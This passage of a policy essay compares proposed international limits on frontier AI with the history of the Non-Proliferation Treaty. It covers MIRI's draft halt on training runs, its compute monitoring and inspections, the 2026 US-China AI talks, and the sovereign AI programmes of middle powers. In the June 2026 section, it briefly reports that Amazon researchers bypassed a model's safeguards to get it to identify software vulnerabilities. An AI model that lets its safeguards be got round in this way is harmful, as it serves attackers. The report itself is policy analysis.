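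Coe and Vaynman find this conflict in several arms races. In the 1990s, Iraq blocked inspectors mostly at Saddam Hussein's palaces and at the agency that guarded him, while the CIA was using inspections to help his opponents. American officials concluded that he was hiding weapons, although his programmes had ended by 1996. Between the world wars, the great powers limited battleships, which spies could count in the dockyard, but not armies or aircraft. Britain refused the inspections that land and air limits would have needed, partly because it did not want France to find out how low its stocks of war material were.

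In the 1980s, the United States and the Soviet Union disagreed for years about inspections for a ban on intermediate-range missiles. They settled on less intrusive visits and a sensor at a missile factory, which showed whether a departing missile was a banned type without revealing the design of the others. Mikhail Gorbachev had also come to power between two rounds of talks, so the sensor may explain only part of the agreement. Officials who dislike a treaty for other reasons can also object to it by claiming that inspectors are spies.

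Among the nuclear holdouts, Israel fits this theory best, because Eshkol wanted to keep Nasser guessing about Dimona. The theory does not help explain why France stayed out, since France would have faced no inspections under the NPT. It also explains little about India's decision, because Indian officials thought the issue hardly worth raising.

Coe and Vaynman suggest that a neutral inspectorate could reduce the danger of espionage by reporting only whether a state has complied, provided both sides trust it not to leak. Better satellites also help because they reduce the need for on-site inspections. Weisiger (2024), in *Obstacles to Renewed Arms Control Negotiations*, treats espionage as only part of the difficulty, since rivals must first have a reason to negotiate.

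### The participation condition

Verdier's model has a simple rule for joining. A state accepts the treaty if the reward, the money it saves by not building a bomb and the penalty it avoids add up to at least the value of a nuclear advantage over its rival. The holdouts' own arguments call for more terms than that. A fuller version, the participation condition, says that a state joins when

others' restraint + side benefits + standing > lost capability + exposure to inspection + lost markets + lost rank

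Side benefits include fuel, technology and the penalties a state avoids by joining. Standing is the approval a state gains by joining, and lost rank is the humiliation of accepting a lower class of membership. Other states' restraint should count only to the extent that it depends on the state's own decision. It depended little on France's decision, so it gave France little reason to join.

The numbers below are invented. They describe two states facing the same treaty. One is an exporter with a strong ally, and the other is a threatened state that has no ally and is close to building a nuclear bomb.

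| Term | Protected exporter | Threatened state |
|---|---|---|
| Others' restraint | 4 | 3 |
| Side benefits | 5 | 3 |
| Standing | 2 | 1 |
| **Total gains** | **11** | **7** |
| Lost capability | 2 | 9 |
| Exposure to inspection | 4 | 4 |
| Lost markets | 4 | 0 |
| Lost rank | 2 | 2 |
| **Total losses** | **12** | **15** |
| **Balance** | **−1** | **−8** |

Both states refuse to join, and both might complain in public about intrusive inspections. Suppose the negotiators respond by protecting trade secrets, which cuts the burden of inspection from 4 to 2 for each state. The exporter's balance rises to +1 and it joins, roughly as West Germany did. The threatened state's balance is still negative, at −6. A defence guarantee that cut its lost capability from 9 to 3 would bring its balance to zero, and a small additional benefit, perhaps a supply of reactor fuel, would then be enough for it to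 join. Without the guarantee, the fuel would have to be worth more than 6, which is twice all the side benefits the state already gets.

The balance also depends on what a state can get without joining the treaty. The Nuclear Suppliers Group's 2008 exemption reduced the side benefits India would get from joining, and Israel's understanding with Nixon removed most of the penalty for refusing.

The condition organises an explanation, and nobody has tested it as a whole. Anyone who chooses the numbers after the event can make it fit any decision, particularly by adjusting standing and rank, which have no agreed unit. It also assumes that a government adds up gains and losses for the whole country. Hymans doubts that leaders can make such a calculation about the bomb, and Gujral's weak coalition in India had its own survival to consider. To test it, a researcher would have to estimate its terms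 before a state decided and say which concession would change the state's decision.

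## What agreements on frontier AI would ask, and where the nuclear comparison fails

No treaty yet limits how powerful an AI model may be, so researchers can still estimate how much joining one would burden a middle power before its government has committed to a position. The burden depends mostly on the treaty's design. The mildest proposals require little more than a staffed telephone line, while the strictest would put any cluster of chips larger than a well-funded university laboratory's under international supervision.

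### Five designs

Under the mildest design, members would report serious AI incidents to one another and compare their methods of testing models. Godek and Elmgren, in *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, propose something similar for Washington and Beijing. They base it on a forum where American and Chinese officers have discussed safety at sea since 1998. They argue that such talks last when the meetings are regular, the scope is narrow and both sides benefit. A middle power would give up almost nothing by joining a wider version, though it would face some embarrassment if one of its own companies had an incident to report.

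Binding evaluation would go further. Developers would have to submit their models to tests set by an international body, and governments would have to block the release of any that failed. A middle power would lose the right to decide alone what its companies may release, but it would learn more about the American and Chinese models that its citizens already use.

A two-class treaty would follow the NPT more closely. A few named states would keep training the most powerful models, while the others would give up large training runs and account for their advanced chips in return for access to the named states' models. A middle power would have both France's and India's reasons to refuse, because it would lose the chance to build its own frontier model and would rely on suppliers who could cut it off.

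A halt would instead forbid everyone, including the leaders, to train models above a certain size.

Middle powers could also start an agreement without the United States and China. They would accept limits and restrict trade in chips, equipment or AI services with states that did not. The Montreal Protocol of 1987, which protects the ozone layer, similarly bars its members from trading the chemicals it controls with non-members. For AI, the coalition's members would bear the costs first and might face retaliation from the countries that supply their technology. They would need to control something the leading AI states could not easily replace.

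| Agreement | What a middle power would have to do | What the leading states would have to do |
|---|---|---|
| Incident reporting and shared testing | Report incidents and exchange methods | The same |
| Binding evaluation | Submit models to outside tests and hold back those that fail | The same, with many more models to submit |
| Two-class treaty | Give up large training runs and account for chips | Share access to their models, but go on training |
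| Halt above computing thresholds | Stop large training runs and open computing sites to inspectors | The same |
| Middle-power coalition | Accept limits first and restrict trade with outsiders | Nothing until they join |

### A halt above computing thresholds

In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) drafted a full treaty for a halt that would postpone superintelligence until it is safe to build, potentially for decades. They define superintelligence as AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American organisation that expects superintelligence built with present methods to end in catastrophe.

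The draft measures a training run by the number of arithmetic operations it uses. According to MIRI's *Summary*, the treaty would require monitoring of runs above 10²² operations and ban runs above 10²⁴, as well as further training of an existing model that uses more than 10²³. These limits are low compared with current practice. By 2025 developers had trained about thirty models with more than 10²⁵ operations. Even DeepSeek-R1 and gpt-oss-120B, two models from that year that anyone can download, used four or five times the permitted amount.

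Members would have to move any cluster of chips more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100s into monitored facilities. In 2025 that much hardware cost roughly $500,000. The limits on clusters and on training fit together. An H100 can perform about 10¹⁵ operations a second, and a training run might achieve half of that, so sixteen chips would manage:

16 × 0.5 × 10¹⁵ = 8 × 10¹⁵ operations a second

At this rate, a laboratory would reach 10²² operations in about two weeks and 10²⁴ in about four years. It could run small experiments without supervision, but training a banned model would take it years.

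A new technical body would track chips from the factory onwards and check what the monitored facilities use them for. Any facility whose chips it could not verify would have to close. Developers planning a training run above 10²² FLOP would submit their code and data and need approval from both American and Chinese inspectors on site. Members would restrict research into more efficient training methods and better AI chips. Any member could request a short-notice inspection of another, and a state suspected of a violation would have five days to answer an inquiry. Penalties would include sanctions and, as a last resort, cyber or military attacks on facilities developing superintelligence, even in countries outside the treaty.

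An executive council, at first consisting of only the United States and China, would govern by unanimous consent. Scher and colleagues expect it might admit other states with "significant power or specific leverage over AI development", but they give no rule for how a state would qualify. The French Foreign Ministry complained in 1968 that the NPT would consolidate a world under American and Soviet "dual control". That exaggerated what the NPT would do, but "dual control" would accurately describe a council run by the United States and China.

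The training limits would apply equally to everyone, but the draft allows people to go on using current AI. American and Chinese companies would therefore keep models that nobody else could then legally match. India made a similar complaint about the test ban, which let the nuclear powers keep the data from their earlier explosions.

### How an agreement would end

A government deciding whether to join will want to know how long the limits would last. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke 2026) surveyed arms control and environmental treaties and found none that specifies conditions for ending the whole treaty. They mainly set out how a dissatisfied member can leave. Finke thinks an AI agreement needs more than withdrawal terms, because limits that outlast the danger would waste large benefits.

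Each possible condition for relaxing the limits has a weakness. A fixed expiry date is easy to verify, but developers could spend the last months preparing to resume. A council of experts might judge the danger more accurately, but governments could disagree with it about which risks matter. If the limits ended after a period without AI incidents, someone who wanted to keep the limits could cause an incident. If they ended when all the main states had joined a single global AI project, any of those states could keep the limits in force by refusing to join, much as each of 44 states can block the nuclear test ban.

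Finke recommends a five-year term for the treaty. During that time a new organisation would propose conditions for relaxing the limits, covering rogue AI, catastrophic misuse and disruption to society. If the members could not agree on the conditions, they could extend the treaty by two years or let it end. A member could also leave after extraordinary events by giving four months' notice, which is about how long the fastest construction of a frontier data centre has taken so far. Finke has in mind a state outside the treaty that suddenly acquires enough chips to catch up. If no such state existed, Finke would omit the withdrawal clause. A single capable holdout could therefore weaken every member's commitment.

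MIRI's draft requires twelve months' notice of withdrawal, during which the other members could act to ensure the departing state has no means of building superintelligence. A government with an autonomy doctrine would find Finke's terms much easier to accept. A short treaty would also address Abba Eban's complaint in 1968 about committing Israel for twenty-five years. But a middle power gains less from the leaders' restraint if the leaders can resume after five years.

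### What Washington and Beijing agreed in 2026

Neither government has agreed to anything like this. Their current talks began when Presidents Trump and Xi met in Beijing in May. Afterwards the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, spoke of a protocol to keep powerful models away from "nonstate actors". The Chinese foreign ministry confirmed an "intergovernmental dialogue", according to Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* (2026).

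When Xi visited Washington in September, the two governments agreed to establish a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI, with a round due by November, and to set up a communication channel for AI incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) prints both official statements, which are almost identical. The American one calls the technology "super intelligence", but that is the Trump administration's name for AI in general, so the talks are not necessarily about superintelligence in MIRI's sense.

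The statements left out how the channel would work. It was unclear which incidents would be serious enough to report, according to Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). In mid-November the governments still had not said publicly who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). Bessent said on 10 November that he also expected the two sides to exchange practices for testing advanced models before release. But Trump had said in September that he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

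Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day Bessent said they had agreed that no major military operation should begin "without a human being involved", according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). In the Chinese account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), Xi urged the two countries to coordinate on AI safety and keep AI under human control, but there is no mention of a military agreement. Neither side has explained how such an agreement would work (Udinmwen, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, 2026). Neither Bessent's account nor Xinhua's reports any result from the November round of the dialogue.

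Trump also warned at the Shenzhen talks that regulation could hamper innovation, according to Euronews' *US President Trump rejects global AI regulation* (2026). Three days earlier, his Commerce Department had further restricted China's access to advanced chips. None of the published statements limits models, training runs or chips, provides for inspections, or includes any request to other countries.

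### The comparison with the drafting of the NPT

By August 1967 the United States and the Soviet Union had presented identical drafts of a non-proliferation treaty at Geneva. Washington and Beijing have nothing comparable. Their incident channel is closer to the hotline that Washington and Moscow set up in June 1963, after the Cuban missile crisis. Like that hotline, it requires nothing of other states. The NPT followed the hotline five years later, but the US-China channel may not lead to a treaty. The Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* (2026) argues that without agencies able to evaluate models and set thresholds, the leaders' support "produces a channel rather than a process". By contrast, the IAEA was already ten years old when the superpowers drafted the NPT.

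The superpowers also shared a reason to restrain others. Coe and Vaynman argue that each had seen an ally become more independent by getting the bomb. Washington and Beijing may have a similar interest in keeping dangerous models from terrorists and criminals, and controls to do this would eventually have to cover other countries. But so far they seem more worried about each other than about any other country.

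The NPT was also easier for its sponsors because it let them keep building weapons. A two-class AI treaty would repeat that arrangement, but a treaty to prevent superintelligence would have to restrain the United States and China before anyone else. The NPT's history is therefore a better guide to how middle powers would respond to a treaty between the United States and China than to whether the two governments will write one.

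### Differences that change the prediction

Governments ran the weapons programmes that the NPT restricted, but private companies train most frontier models. A government that joined an AI agreement would mainly be restricting businesses, so industrial interests would probably matter more than they did in the 1960s, when they delayed West Germany's and Japan's entry into the treaty but did not prevent it. Companies would also keep applying pressure after a state joined. Finke expects them to work hard at meeting the conditions for relaxing the limits, whether or not the danger has passed.

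These companies depend on chips from very few suppliers. Nvidia designs most AI chips, TSMC makes them in Taiwan, and TSMC's most advanced machines come only from ASML in the Netherlands. India and Israel got foreign help with their first reactors but could later make plutonium without it. A state that wants to stay near the frontier in AI has to keep buying new chips, so it is easier to threaten. Canada's ultimatum to South Korea over a reactor might be a better precedent than the American failure to change India's position. Washington can apply this pressure without a treaty, and its November restrictions also cover data centres outside China where Chinese customers rent computing power.

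Dependence can also have the opposite effect. American refusals to share nuclear technology helped convince French leaders that they needed their own. The Netherlands and Taiwan control steps in chip production that the leading AI powers cannot easily replace, which gives them more leverage over an AI agreement than most non-nuclear states had over the NPT.

A trained model is a file that anyone who has it can copy. A middle power could therefore give up large training runs and still use a capable model released by someone else, which makes a halt easier to accept. Copying also makes a two-class treaty harder to maintain, because a single leak or public release could give the lower class what the treaty denies it. But a state that relies on adapting other people's models should worry about the draft's lower limit on further training, which could restrict companies that have never trained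 a large model.

The NPT could divide states by whether they had exploded a nuclear device before 1967, because an explosion is a distinct event that other states can usually detect. AI has no such event, since models improve gradually and a state may be strong in one use and weak in another. Any list of states allowed to train the largest models would look arbitrary, and states just below the cutoff would campaign to move it. They would also have a reason to train as much as possible before the deadline, much as France finished its nuclear tests before signing the test ban. A limit on training avoids the need for a list, though MIRI's council still ranks states in another form.

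The amount of plutonium needed for a bomb has changed little since 1968, but the computing needed to reach a given level of AI ability keeps falling. If that amount fell by two-thirds each year, a model that takes 10²⁵ operations to train today would fit under a limit of 10²⁴ in just over two years. The limit would have to come down to keep the same effect, so a state joining the agreement could not know how much it was giving up. Under the draft, the technical body could lower the limits unless a council member vetoed the change, and its director could make emergency changes for thirty days. France would have objected to this kind of foreign control even if it had no plans to train a large model.

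Verification would also be weaker. Inspectors can count chips but cannot physically measure a training run. INFCIRC/153 satisfied West Germany and Japan because inspectors could measure the nuclear material entering and leaving a plant without learning how its machines worked. With AI, the code and data that show whether a run is legal are often the developer's main trade secrets. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that their agreement could leak sensitive information. Their draft would let inspectors read the material on the developer's premises and would allow limits on the speed of connections between chips, which affects what a cluster can train. Limiting connections is a little like the inspections in Brazil, where inspectors checked the pipes around the centrifuges without seeing the machines. Verifying bans on research would be harder still and would rely on interviews and whistleblowers.

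Compared with the nuclear case, reliance on foreign chips makes an agreement on frontier AI harder for middle powers to refuse, and the freedom to use existing models makes it easier to accept. Limits that change over time and intrusive inspections make it harder to accept. Because these differences have opposing effects, the nuclear record is probably more useful for predicting which objections middle powers will raise than for predicting how many will stay out.

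### Why states behind the frontier might promote an agreement

A middle power might not need to be persuaded to join an agreement on frontier AI. It is unlikely to win a race against the United States and China, whether or not it signs. If the race continues, the leaders' military and economic advantages may grow, and the middle power's companies and ministries will come to depend on foreign models. It would also suffer from any catastrophe those models caused, despite having no say in how they were built. A limit on the most powerful models would restrain the leaders immediately and the middle power only later, if ever.

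The middle power might even catch up. Suppose it would otherwise stay two years behind the leaders. If they stopped at today's level and it could continue to that level, it would close the gap in about two years. It would also get information from international testing that American and Chinese companies do not have to share with it now. On this argument, middle powers should be the ones promoting a treaty, and the leaders are the likely holdouts.

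Some recent events fit this pattern. Trump opposes global rules while the United States leads the race, and Xi calls for coordination while China is somewhat behind. In September 2026 middle powers themselves called for control of frontier models. But it is easy for a government to call for restraint before anyone has written down what it would have to give up.

Non-nuclear states gained something different from the NPT, mainly a promise from their neighbours not to build the bomb, in exchange for the same promise from them. From the nuclear states they got only a commitment to negotiate on disarmament, with no deadline. They also tried to limit the nuclear states directly. India called for a halt to testing in 1954, but a treaty banning all nuclear tests was not agreed until 1996 and is still not in force. The 2017 Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons has 95 signatories by Finke's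 count, none of which has nuclear weapons. States behind the frontier can write a treaty and get many others to join without restraining anyone ahead of them.

The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 is a closer precedent because it limited the leading naval powers too. Japan accepted three tons of battleship for every five allowed to Britain and to the United States, and in return these two richer countries agreed to limit how far they outbuilt it. Japan gained from this, but many Japanese resented the lower quota, and in 1934 their government gave notice that it would leave.

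How much a middle power would gain from an AI treaty depends on where the limit is set. Under MIRI's threshold, a middle power could not catch up by training its own models, because the leaders' existing models already exceed the limit. It would also lose access to better models it might have bought from the leaders. A government that doubted the danger of superintelligence could reasonably decide that such a treaty was not in its interest.

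States may also be tempted to stay out while others join. A state far behind the frontier would benefit from the leaders' restraint whether or not it signed, and its absence would do little harm at first. The absence of a state just behind the leaders would be a bigger problem. Scher and colleagues estimate that if only the United States and China stopped, the next-closest developer would probably catch up within a couple of years. A state in that position could gain more by staying out than by joining, provided the leaders kept their promise and did not punish it.

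Scher and colleagues think a determined American and Chinese coalition could bring in nearly every state by offering security and access to AI infrastructure, backed by sanctions. The NPT's 191 members make this plausible. But the NPT has lasted for decades without India, Israel and Pakistan, while a halt could fail if one capable state stayed out and trained the kind of model it was meant to prevent.

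## National AI programmes, foreign dependence and industrial lobbying

As far as published estimates show, no company based in France, India, Israel, South Korea, Japan or the United Arab Emirates (UAE) has trained a frontier model. Schwab and colleagues put the frontier at 10²⁶ training operations, as does a 2025 Californian law. A ban on models above that threshold would therefore require these states to give up the prospect of building one, much as the NPT required West Germany and Japan to give up the option of building a bomb. But all six governments are funding some form of sovereign AI, meaning a national programme to own or control AI models, computing power or data. As these programmes grow, a ban would require the states to give up more.

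### What six states are building

In the table, the size of Japan's cluster comes from Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026), the Indian supercomputer from Shreya Joshi's *Early Lessons in the Pursuit of Sovereign AI* (2026), the French data centre from McNeil's *EU lays out $11.4 billion for 7 AI gigafactories* (2026), and the French spending from Atlantico's *Mistral peut-il sauver l’Europe de son retard sur l’IA ?* (2026). Governments, companies and newspapers gave the other figures between 2024 and early 2026, so some of those are probably out of date.

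| State | Main developers | Computing power | Public money |
|---|---|---|---|
| France | Mistral | One of the EU's largest AI data centres, run by Mistral | €655 million announced in June 2026 |
| India | Sarvam AI | About 38,000 processors for rent at a subsidy, and an 8-exaflop supercomputer agreed with the UAE | About ₹104 billion ($1.2 billion) over five years from 2024 |
| Israel | AI21 Labs | A partly state-funded data centre with about 4,000 Nvidia chips | A grant of 160 million shekels towards computing |
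| South Korea | LG, SK Telecom, Upstage | More than 260,000 Nvidia chips promised to the government and four companies | About 10 trillion won ($7 billion) for AI in 2026 |
| Japan | Preferred Networks, SoftBank, Noetra | A planned cluster of about 27,500 Nvidia chips | About ¥1 trillion ($6.5 billion) planned over five years |
| UAE | Technology Innovation Institute, G42 | A planned 5-gigawatt campus in Abu Dhabi, largely for American companies | Mostly spent through state-owned companies, with no comparable total |

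For its size, South Korea has the strongest record in building AI models. Its science ministry counts eight notable Korean models in 2025, compared with 59 American and 35 Chinese ones, and another four Korean models in the first half of 2026. Brookings still ranks the Korean models below the best American and Chinese systems. France's Mistral has not kept pace with OpenAI or China's DeepSeek, according to McNeil.

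These programmes are small next to American ones. Five American companies may spend more than $700 billion on data centres and other equipment in 2026. But the programmes are enormous next to the limits in Scher and colleagues' draft treaty: 16 Nvidia H100 chips for an unmonitored cluster and 10²⁴ operations for a training run. Noetra, a Japanese venture with 44 investors, plans to train models for robots and factories on Nvidia's newer Rubin chips. Even if each Rubin were no faster than an H100, and training used half its capacity, the cluster would manage:

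27,500 × 0.5 × 10¹⁵ ≈ 1.4 × 10¹⁹ operations a second

At that rate, Noetra would reach the threshold for the draft's ban in less than a day and 10²⁶ operations in about twelve weeks. India's new supercomputer, at half its rated speed, would pass the ban threshold in three days. Neither machine would let its owner catch up with the leaders, who will have advanced further by then. But by accepting the ban, the Japanese and Indian governments would give up the main use of equipment they had just bought.

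### Who could cut them off

Most of this equipment is American. Nvidia supplied processors for 52 per cent of the national AI infrastructure projects in a survey that Joshi cites. The Indian supercomputer will run on chips from another American company, Cerebras, and Emirati money will pay for it. The EU's five largest cloud providers are all American. Mistral, the company that French politicians most often name as the alternative, relies increasingly on Nvidia's hardware and on Microsoft for financing and customers.

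The UAE has already changed its policy to keep its American supplies. In 2024 G42, its state-backed technology group, sold its Chinese investments and agreed to remove Chinese equipment to satisfy Washington. Microsoft then invested $1.5 billion in G42. South Korea had similarly ratified the NPT to get its Canadian reactor.

Israel's government buys cloud services from Google and Amazon under a $1.2 billion contract signed in 2021, and its military has also used Microsoft's. In September 2025 Microsoft withdrew some services from an Israeli military unit after the *Guardian* reported that the unit was using them for mass surveillance of Palestinians. Microsoft made that decision itself, which no supplier of reactors or aircraft to Israel did in the 1960s.

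South Korea has tried hardest to keep foreign parts out of its AI models. In January 2026 its government dropped Naver, the country's largest internet company, from a state-funded competition to build a national model because Naver had reused part of a Chinese one. The remaining competitors still train on Nvidia's chips.

### Eighteen days in June 2026

On 9 June 2026 the American company Anthropic released its newest model in two versions. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was for general use. Mythos 5 had fewer, and went only to a small group of trusted organisations that use it to find and fix software flaws. On 12 June the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend access for all foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States, including the company's foreign employees. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone, according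 to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026).

According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the government did not explain its security concern in its letter. Officials had apparently seen a report by Amazon researchers, who had bypassed Fable's safeguards and got it to identify software vulnerabilities. Anthropic, which had an obvious interest in the outcome, replied that weaker models could find the same vulnerabilities and that a narrow flaw was no reason to recall a product used by hundreds of millions of people.

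The government restored access to Mythos 5 for some American organisations on 26 June and lifted the controls on 30 June. Fable 5 became available worldwide again the next day, but Anthropic was still working with officials to widen access to Mythos 5 for its partners, including foreign ones. According to DW, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that he had lifted the restrictions after Anthropic agreed to look for and address security risks. Anthropic also promised the government earlier access to future models for testing.

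The administration also stopped OpenAI from publicly releasing its GPT-5.6 model for a time, according to *How Middle Powers Can Survive the AI Race* (Winter-Levy, 2026). Shamir (2026), in *What Export Controls on Anthropic’s Most Advanced Models Mean for Europe*, thinks Washington may have wanted to block Fable for everyone, including Americans, and used export controls because they were the tool available.

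### A weak copy of the McMahon Act

The order of June 2026 resembles the McMahon Act, one of the grievances behind France's autonomy doctrine, but it was much milder. It lasted 18 days and treated all allies alike, whereas Britain got an exception to the McMahon Act that France never did. The order also did little damage. Shamir points out that Europeans could still use OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which he considers comparable to Fable, and freely available models that were only months behind. European governments also had not yet built American models deeply into their administration.

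Suez may be the closer comparison, because it was more a sudden demonstration of dependence than a lasting refusal. Suez and the cut-off each strengthened an existing policy. France had voted for its plutonium reactors four years before Suez, and the European Commission had presented a package of laws on technological sovereignty nine days before the cut-off.

French politicians spoke as if they were founding a doctrine. Gabriel Attal, the presidential candidate of Macron's party, compared the order to Iran's blockade of the Strait of Hormuz, and Jordan Bardella of the far right also called for sovereign AI. Bruno Retailleau, another candidate, said that a nation dependent on others for its technology could be unplugged overnight (Nolan, 2026, *The shutdown of Anthropic’s Mythos model sparks a global scramble*). Support this broad could outlast the 2027 election, but in December the candidates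 still disagreed about how to achieve technological sovereignty and how much to rely on Europe for it (Euronews, 2026, *France's AI crossroads*).

President Macron meanwhile tried to regain access to the models. At the G7 summit in Evian on 17 June, he discussed with other leaders and the heads of American companies how to supply them through "trusted partners" (Bloomberg, *Macron Seeks Way Around Trump’s Ban on Anthropic’s AI Models*, 2026). De Gaulle had refused Polaris missiles because of the conditions attached, whereas Macron sought conditions that Washington would accept. His position is not a doctrine of autonomy, but it makes sense for a country that needs the models now and cannot yet make them.

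### Speeches and budgets

Much of the response consisted of statements and recommendations, which cost nothing. Renew Europe's *The suspension of access to Anthropic's frontier AI models* (2026) condemned the order on behalf of the liberal group in the European Parliament. *Dependence Day?* (2026), a note from the French AI and Digital Council, an advisory body, urged France and Europe to build their own frontier research and computing power. Szczepanski (2026), in *Fable 5*, replied in effect that Europe already had plenty of plans and rhetoric but lacked technological results.

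Most of the money that followed the cut-off came from earlier plans. France had announced its €655 million by 17 June, five days after the order, so officials had probably prepared most of it beforehand. The Commission's sovereignty package also predated the cut-off. It sets a target of €422 billion of investment over ten years without specifying who will pay. It would require only about a tenth of public cloud contracts to meet a strong European standard. Cristina Caffarra, an economist who campaigns for European suppliers, called the package "very feeble".

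On 30 July the Commission invited bids for up to seven "gigafactories", data centres with at least 100,000 advanced chips each. It offered up to €10 billion of public money, about half of it from national governments. The Commission had first announced the scheme in February 2025, with a figure of €20 billion, and Brookings reads the tender as a smaller public commitment. *Europe's billion-euro offensive* (Krempl, 2026) reports that 19 EU states launched an industrial AI project worth more than €10 billion in September. Governments usually need years to prepare such projects, so planning for this one probably also began before the order.

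The clearest new commitment is a joint research laboratory, the European Future AI Initiative (EFAI). Finland, France, Germany, Italy, Luxembourg, the Netherlands and Poland launched it with the European Commission on 2 December, according to Élysée's *L'Europe lance EFAI* (2026). Private partners have promised €800 million over five years, and governments will add computing time, according to Libnanews' *Intelligence artificielle : sept pays européens lancent le laboratoire EFAI* (2026). Telecompaper's *EU countries team up with private sector on AI frontier research lab* reports that initial funding is more than €1 billion and that work is expected to start in the second quarter of 2027. Meta plans to invest $125 billion in 2026, which is more than €1 billion every four days.

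In November Macron called for a larger target of one gigawatt of computing capacity before the end of 2028, at a cost of about €50 billion over five years, according to *IA : Macron veut doter l’Europe d’un gigawatt de capacité de calcul* (Njeh, 2026). That money still has to be raised, and Macron leaves office in 2027.

There is even less sign of a turn outside Europe. The Korean competition, the Indian subsidies and the Emirati campus all began before June. India's foreign minister, S. Jaishankar, said in December that AI made both national capabilities and trusted partnerships crucial (Hindustan Times, *AI to reshape global order, India needs stronger capabilities, trusted partnerships*, 2026). The EU even moved closer to Washington in late June by joining Pax Silica, an American-led supply-chain alliance, despite France's initial objections.

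### France, Germany and Italy against rules for models

European companies were trying to shape the rules on AI long before the cut-off. In autumn 2023, negotiators finishing the EU's AI Act were close to agreeing on binding duties for developers of foundation models, the general-purpose models on which other products run. In November, France, Germany and Italy circulated a joint paper opposing these duties. They wanted the law to regulate uses of AI and leave the models to codes of conduct, at first without penalties.

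Mistral, founded that spring, had been asking for much the same. Its chief executive, Arthur Mensch, argued in public that the law should cover products rather than the underlying models. Cédric O, Macron's digital minister until 2022 and by then an adviser to Mistral and a shareholder in it, warned that the Act could kill the company. In Germany, Aleph Alpha also campaigned against strict rules for models.

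Mistral clearly had access to the French government, but ministers may not have needed persuading. They already wanted a French competitor to the American companies, for reasons of autonomy as well as profit. Italy took the same position without a comparable company to protect. American developers also wanted lighter duties, so the three governments were helping Mistral's rivals too.

In December the negotiators kept binding duties for all general-purpose models but reserved the strictest for those trained with more than 10²⁵ operations. At the time, probably only one or two American models exceeded that threshold. Macron criticised the deal anyway, warning that Europe would regulate things it no longer invented. He was protecting French companies' freedom to develop models they had not yet built, much as India in 1968 kept open the option of a bomb it had not yet decided to build.

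France accepted the EU AI Act in February 2024, after asking that its application protect trade secrets and leave room for competitive European models. West Germany had wanted similar protection from nuclear inspectors, and it too joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty once it had most of what it asked for. Later in February 2024, Mistral announced a partnership with Microsoft, which invested €15 million. Some members of the European Parliament felt misled because they had heard so much about the need for a European alternative.

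### What the companies want now

In July 2025 Mistral's Mensch and the heads of dozens of other European companies asked the Commission to postpone the Act's main duties for two years. But Mistral signed the EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose models the same month. In November 2026, according to Njeh, Mistral and Canada's Cohere joined Anthropic and OpenAI in committing to independent audits before models are released. Mistral and Cohere seem readier to accept outside checks when the checks are voluntary, or when their larger competitors face the same ones.

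By 2026, money and customers mattered at least as much to Mistral and Aleph Alpha as regulation. In June Mistral was reportedly seeking $3.5 billion from investors at a valuation of $23.2 billion. Macron wants some of Europe's new computing capacity reserved for European companies, and said the planned gigawatt of capacity would let Mistral "stay in the competition". Aleph Alpha has merged with Cohere. On 3 December eight large European groups promised to work together on AI projects, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *8 firms back projects to help EU compete in AI race*.

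Mistral has also begun renting out computing power and hosting other developers' models. A company in that business could tolerate a ban on its own largest training runs if customers kept using existing models. It would lose more from rules that closed its data centres or cut off its chip supply. Treaty negotiators might therefore find Mistral easier to satisfy than they would have in 2023, when it had little to sell except its models.

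### The argument over sovereign AI

Few advocates of sovereign AI think a middle power can do everything itself. Brookings recommends "modular sovereignty", in which Europe, Japan and South Korea would share large training runs, computing power and testing while each kept control of its own applications. They would concentrate on systems such as hospitals, power grids and railways, where buyers care which government has authority over the supplier. The aim is to have enough alternatives that no single supplier can dictate terms.

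Shamir sees computing capacity as leverage for Europe. Leading American developers are so short of it that Anthropic agreed in May to pay $1.25 billion a month to rent some from a competitor. If Europe hosted more of their data centres, cutting Europe off would hurt them more. But the June order applied to a company and to the nationality of its users, wherever the machines were, so hosting data centres would have given Europe no legal protection. At most, it would have given Anthropic another reason to lobby against the order.

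Anton Leicht, a fellow at the Carnegie Endowment, is the best-known sceptic. As Schwab and colleagues summarise his view, the impulse towards sovereignty is a miscalibrated reflex that leaves these states on a "permanent periphery". He would rather they sold the United States things it needs, such as chipmaking machines, memory chips and factory capacity. They could also offer American companies data centres in return for guaranteed access to models. He prefers contracts with companies to treaties with Washington, because the companies would then have their own investments to defend if the government tried to cut off an ally.

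Leicht thinks a joint frontier model would be the only sure protection if access to the best models turned out to be decisive. He estimates that it would cost a group of allied democracies roughly $500 billion over four years, and doubts that any finance ministry would pay its share. That is $125 billion a year, the same as Meta's planned investment for 2026, and Shamir notes that Meta's models still trail those of OpenAI and Anthropic. The project would also need about three million advanced Nvidia chips, which Washington could refuse to supply.

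Sandra Wachter, a professor at Oxford, doubts that catching up with the best models is worth the cost if they are only a few percentage points better. She told Nolan that Europe should build smaller and more efficient models, and that talk of a race mostly helps the companies already in it.

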